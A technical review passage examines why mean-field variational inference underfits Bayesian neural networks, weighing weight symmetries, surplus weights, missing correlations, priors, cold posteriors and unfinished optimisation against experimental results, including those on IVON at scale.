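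The 16-layer network is the exception. Its test loss of 2.28 is close to log 10, or 2.30, the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability. This also explains its low calibration error. Removing symmetries may have improved the network, but so may the fixed weights' size, which was much larger than that of ordinary initial weights. A deep network without skip connections can lose its signal between layers, and larger weights may have prevented this. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that such large values could change training in ways unrelated to symmetry.

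Having fewer weights to train does not explain the gains from fixing some of them. An ordinary ResNet20, narrowed to have a matching number of trainable weights, reached 46.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 25 epochs, slightly below the 46.8% of the full-sized one.

Another of their experiments suggests that fixed weights do more than break permutation symmetry. They trained models to predict an image classifier's accuracy from its weights. One of these models gives the same prediction for any order of the hidden units, so permutations cannot affect it. It still explained more of the variation in accuracy among classifiers with fixed weights (94%) than among ordinary ones (86%).

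The experiment also left most continuous redundancy in place. It fixed only eight weights per unit in the fully connected networks, so nearly all the directions that the data do not determine remained. The results are therefore evidence about permutations, and perhaps rescaling, but provide little evidence about how much surplus weights contribute to the failure.

### Reordering one solution to match another

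Rossi, Singh and Hannagan (2023), in *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors*, fitted two mean-field Gaussians from different random starting points. They kept the network unchanged and reordered its units after training to test whether the two Gaussians were approximately permuted copies of each other.

To compare the two trained solutions, they followed the Wasserstein path, which moves probability from one distribution to the other over the shortest distance. For mean-field Gaussians, every mean and standard deviation changes linearly along this path. Halfway between N(−1, 0.01) and N(1, 0.01), for example, the path gives N(0, 0.01), whereas an equal mixture would keep half of the probability around each original mean. The mixture's loss showed no barrier, because every network drawn from the mixture comes from one of the two trained solutions.

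The alignment algorithm looks for the permutation P that minimises the squared Wasserstein distance

‖m₀ − Pm₁‖² + ‖s₀ − Ps₁‖²,

where m₀ and m₁ contain the means of the two solutions and s₀ and s₁ their standard deviations. The orderings of neighbouring layers affect each other, so finding the best combination is computationally intractable in general. The algorithm instead holds all layers but one fixed, finds the best ordering for that layer, and repeats this for the other layers until nothing changes. It usually finishes within a minute, but may miss the best permutation.

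Rossi and colleagues rejected the KL divergence for this step because they mistakenly derived that it does not depend on the standard deviations. In fact, it contains the ratios of matched variances. If both solutions have one weight with standard deviation 0.1 and one with 1, those ratios add up to 2 when the weights are matched correctly and 100.01 when they are swapped. The Wasserstein distance is still a valid choice.

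Without alignment, the averaged predictions became much worse between the two solutions. Alignment removed this barrier for networks with three hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nearly removed it for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. The prior's variance had no measurable effect on the barriers after alignment. On CIFAR-100, a substantial barrier remained, which could mean either that no suitable permutation exists or that the algorithm failed to find one.

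These results are evidence against the idea that mean-field Gaussians settle midway between all the copies. Such a solution would give every unit in a layer the same distribution, so reordering the units would not change it and could not remove a barrier. Alignment otherwise provides little evidence about underfitting, because reordering a solution's units changes neither its predictions nor its ELBO.

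### Width connects the means but not the predictions

Rossi and colleagues found that widening ResNet20 lowered the barrier only after alignment. They measured the barrier using the averaged predictions of sampled networks, so the single network at the mean weights might have behaved differently. In the experiment described earlier, Ryum and Kang measured the barrier for both on the same unaligned paths, at 1, 8, 16 and 32 times the standard width. They first corrected overconfidence and underconfidence by dividing the network outputs by a fitted softmax temperature. After this correction, the barrier for the mean-weight network fell as width increased, but the barrier for the averaged predictions stayed large.

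A small example shows where the fourfold loss of signal at the midpoint comes from. Suppose a layer in the first network doubles the first coordinate of its input and ignores the second, and its input is (1, 0). The matching layer in the other network doubles the second coordinate and ignores the first, and its input is (0, 1). At the midpoint, the average weight matrix is the identity, and the layer's input is proportional to (1, 1). The output therefore has the same squared length as the input, whereas in each trained network it was four times as large. The noise from sampling the weights depends only on their standard deviations and the size of the input, so it is four times as strong relative to the signal at the midpoint.

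The mean network still works with the weaker signal because its output points in a useful direction, but sampled networks add noise at every layer. In the trained networks, the median increase in the noise ratio was 2.8 at standard width, 3.9 at 16 times that width and 3.8 at 32 times. Wider networks are closer to the example, where each weight matrix does not respond to the other network's input. This helps to connect the means but makes the noise stronger relative to the signal.

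Ryum and Kang extended their halving of the standard deviations at the midpoint to the whole path, multiplying them at each point τ by

c(τ) = (1 − τ)² + τ².

This factor is 1 at both ends and ½ in the middle, where it cancels the fourfold increase. After the temperature correction, it removed most of the barrier in the averaged predictions. Without the correction, it reduced the barrier by about half, from 1.66 to 0.90 nats at 16 times the standard width and from 1.59 to 0.72 nats at 32 times.

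Permutation alone cannot explain this pattern. With all the hidden units in their original order, widening the network connected the means, and shrinking the standard deviations then brought the averaged predictions closer to the means. The remaining obstacle was noise relative to the signal. Alignment probably works partly for the same reason, since matching units produce similar outputs, and averaging similar outputs does not weaken the signal.

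The noise ratio does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. Doubling the standard deviations of a trained network also multiplies its noise ratio by four. At 32 times the standard width, doubling them reduced accuracy about as much as moving to the midpoint did. At 16 times the standard width, moving to the midpoint reduced accuracy by 15 percentage points more than doubling did.

The standard deviations contained almost no information from the data. They started at 0.01 and ended near 0.026, while the prior's standard deviation was 0.1. In two control runs, their median was within 0.1% of the value the same training steps would produce with the KL term alone. Since the KL term alone would eventually move every standard deviation to 0.1, training stopped long before they converged. The noise in this experiment therefore depended on the length of training and the learning rate. Ryum and Kang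 had copied most of their settings from Rossi and colleagues, whose standard deviations may have been just as far from convergence.

### Symmetries in large posteriors

If redundancy were the main difference between a mean-field Gaussian and the posterior, removing the symmetries from both should bring them much closer together. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2024) makes this comparison. It approximates the posterior with 1,000 independently trained networks and compares samples from several methods with it, using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero if two distributions are equal. It measures this discrepancy before and after removing the symmetries by rescaling and sorting the units of all networks.

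| Method | Discrepancy, MNIST | After removing symmetries | Discrepancy, CIFAR-100 | After removing symmetries | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field Gaussian | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.0090 | 0.0102 | 57.9% |
| Ten mean-field Gaussians | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.0061 | 0.0056 | 66.5% |
| Laplace approximation | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.0057 | 0.0070 | 75.1% |
| Ten Laplace approximations | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.0006 | 0.0043 | 78.9% |

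Removing symmetries lowered the discrepancy of a single mean-field Gaussian by 9% for the MNIST network, which had only 392 weights, and raised it for the CIFAR-100 network, a ResNet-18, so most of the mismatch remained. The comparison is rough because removing symmetries changes the scale of the weights, which affects the discrepancy. The independently trained networks used as the target are also not samples from the exact posterior, as Laurent and colleagues acknowledge.

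The accuracies support the same conclusion. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained mean-field solutions raised accuracy by 8.6 points, so the solutions must represent different functions, since averaging over permuted copies of one solution would leave its predictions unchanged. Laurent and colleagues also compared the predictions of the 1,000 ResNet-18 networks in pairs and found no two that were nearly the same. Separate training runs evidently do not end at exactly the same function, even where a permutation can connect the solutions with little loss.

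Rescaling persists in trained networks too. Laurent and colleagues proved that each network has a unique rescaling that minimizes the squared length of its weights, and computed it for many small networks. None of the networks had reached it in training, even with weight decay. They attribute this to noise in stochastic gradient descent, which they say is stronger than the pull towards balanced weights. It is unclear whether this affects mean-field inference, because they did not vary the amount of rescaling and measure the effect on predictions.

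### Rival explanations

Several other causes could produce underfitting, alone or together with redundancy. They make different predictions about what should help:

| Possible cause | What should improve predictions |
|---|---|
| The approximation compromises between permuted copies | Removing the copies |
| Surplus weights make narrow distributions too expensive | Fewer surplus weights, or an approximation that stays wide in surplus directions |
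| The approximation lacks correlations that affect the function | A richer covariance, even in an identifiable network |
| The prior on the weights is poor | A different prior, under exact inference as well |
| The exact posterior is too wide | A sharper posterior, under exact inference as well |
| Training is noisy or unfinished | A better optimiser or longer training, with the same objective |

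Approximations that allow correlations between weights have had mixed results. They did not improve accuracy in Farquhar and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, and they usually made predictions worse in Trippe and Turner's small regression experiments. Lim and colleagues' 16-layer network failed even though its approximation allowed correlations.

The averaging model of Kurle and colleagues suggests why a few correlations may not be enough. With 100 weights, the exact posterior is narrow in one direction and as wide as the prior in the other 99. An approximation whose covariance is a diagonal matrix plus a rank-4 matrix can add width in only four directions, so if it is narrow enough to fit the data, it is too narrow in at least 95 of the other 99. A full covariance matrix can represent the right correlations, which removes the problem in this model.

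Missing correlations and continuous redundancy are therefore partly the same explanation. In the linear network of Kobialka and colleagues, surplus units spread the information about the slope over many small covariances. Without surplus units, there would be fewer correlations to miss, and surplus units would not make an approximation worse if it could represent all the correlations. But the posterior can also have correlations between weights that are not redundant, as in a linear regression with correlated inputs. An experiment that changes only the covariance cannot distinguish the two cases.

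A poor prior should harm accurate sampling as much as variational inference. But Kobialka and colleagues found that sampling with a Gaussian prior beat mean-field inference by 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10, so the prior does not explain most of that gap. It can still explain failures on unfamiliar inputs, since replacing it with a Gaussian process prior improved detection of those inputs. A poor prior also does more damage when redundancy pulls the variational approximation towards it.

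**Cold posteriors.** Some Bayesian networks predict better when the practitioner replaces the posterior with

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T), with T < 1.

A temperature T below one makes the posterior sharper, or colder. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel and colleagues reported that colder posteriors predict better, which is known as the cold posterior effect. They used a stochastic sampler, which has no variational family, so the penalty for redundant weights in variational inference cannot explain their result. Izmailov and colleagues later found little sign of the effect with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and attributed it largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered images. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) still mentions the possibility that narrower distributions generalise better.

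For a mean-field Gaussian, however, redundancy alone can make a cold temperature useful. Fitting q to p_T is equivalent to maximising

E_q[log p(D | w)] + E_q[log p(w)] − T · E_q[log q(w)],

so the temperature changes only the reward for a wide approximation. In the averaging model with 100 weights, ten observations and unit variances, ordinary mean-field inference gives the average f a variance of 0.91, while the exact value is 0.09. The mean-field variance is proportional to T, so T = 0.1 corrects it. The mean stays at its exact value of 0.91, because the first two terms keep their relative weights. This is an advantage over shrinking the whole KL term, which also weakens the prior's effect on the mean.

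If cooling improves a mean-field approximation, that is not evidence that the exact posterior is too wide. Testing that requires cooling an accurate sampler on the same model and data as well. If only the mean-field approximation improves, the problem is in the approximation, although features other than redundancy could also make it too wide.

Some of the failure may come from noisy or unfinished optimisation. Mean-field training samples the weights at every step, which adds noise to the gradients. In the experiments of Lim and colleagues, the advantage of fixed weights shrinks, which suggests that slow training accounts for part of the deficit. Ryum and Kang's standard deviations had not converged, a clear case of unfinished training. Optimisation does not explain every failure, however. In Trippe and Turner's Boston experiment, the ELBO kept rising while the predictions got worse, and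 the theorem of Coker and colleagues concerns the global optimum.

### Mean-field training at scale

The best evidence that optimisation matters comes from large networks. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim et al., 2024) used the mean-field optimiser IVON to train ResNets and the language model GPT-2 from scratch. IVON consistently matched or outperformed the standard optimiser Adam with nearly the same amount of computation, and it gave better predictive uncertainty. In 2026, *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* reported that variational learning also performed about as well as AdamW in reinforcement learning.

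These networks have all the usual permutation symmetries, and GPT-2 also has the large continuous redundancies of attention layers. Redundant weights are therefore not enough to make mean-field training fail. By contrast, Laurent and colleagues trained a mean-field ResNet-18 with Bayes by Backprop and reached 57.9% on CIFAR-100, 17 points below the Laplace approximation on the same architecture. The experiments used different settings but the same family of approximations, and ResNets have the same kinds of weight symmetry. Much of that deficit is therefore probably due to the training method.

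IVON's success is consistent with the theory of continuous redundancy, which predicts the worst underfitting when there are many surplus weights per observation. Coker and colleagues' guarantee for networks with one hidden layer requires the width to grow faster than the square of the number of observations. For 50,000 training images, that square is 2.5 billion, far more than the width of any practical layer.

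IVON may also avoid the problem by not fitting the variances closely. Fadel and colleagues found that the weights of a network trained with IVON had nearly equal variances. If the variances barely depend on the data, the penalty for surplus weights is almost constant and cannot pull the means towards the prior. Shen and colleagues show that mean-field training can produce accurate large networks, but a network can predict well even if its weight distribution is much wider or narrower than the exact posterior.
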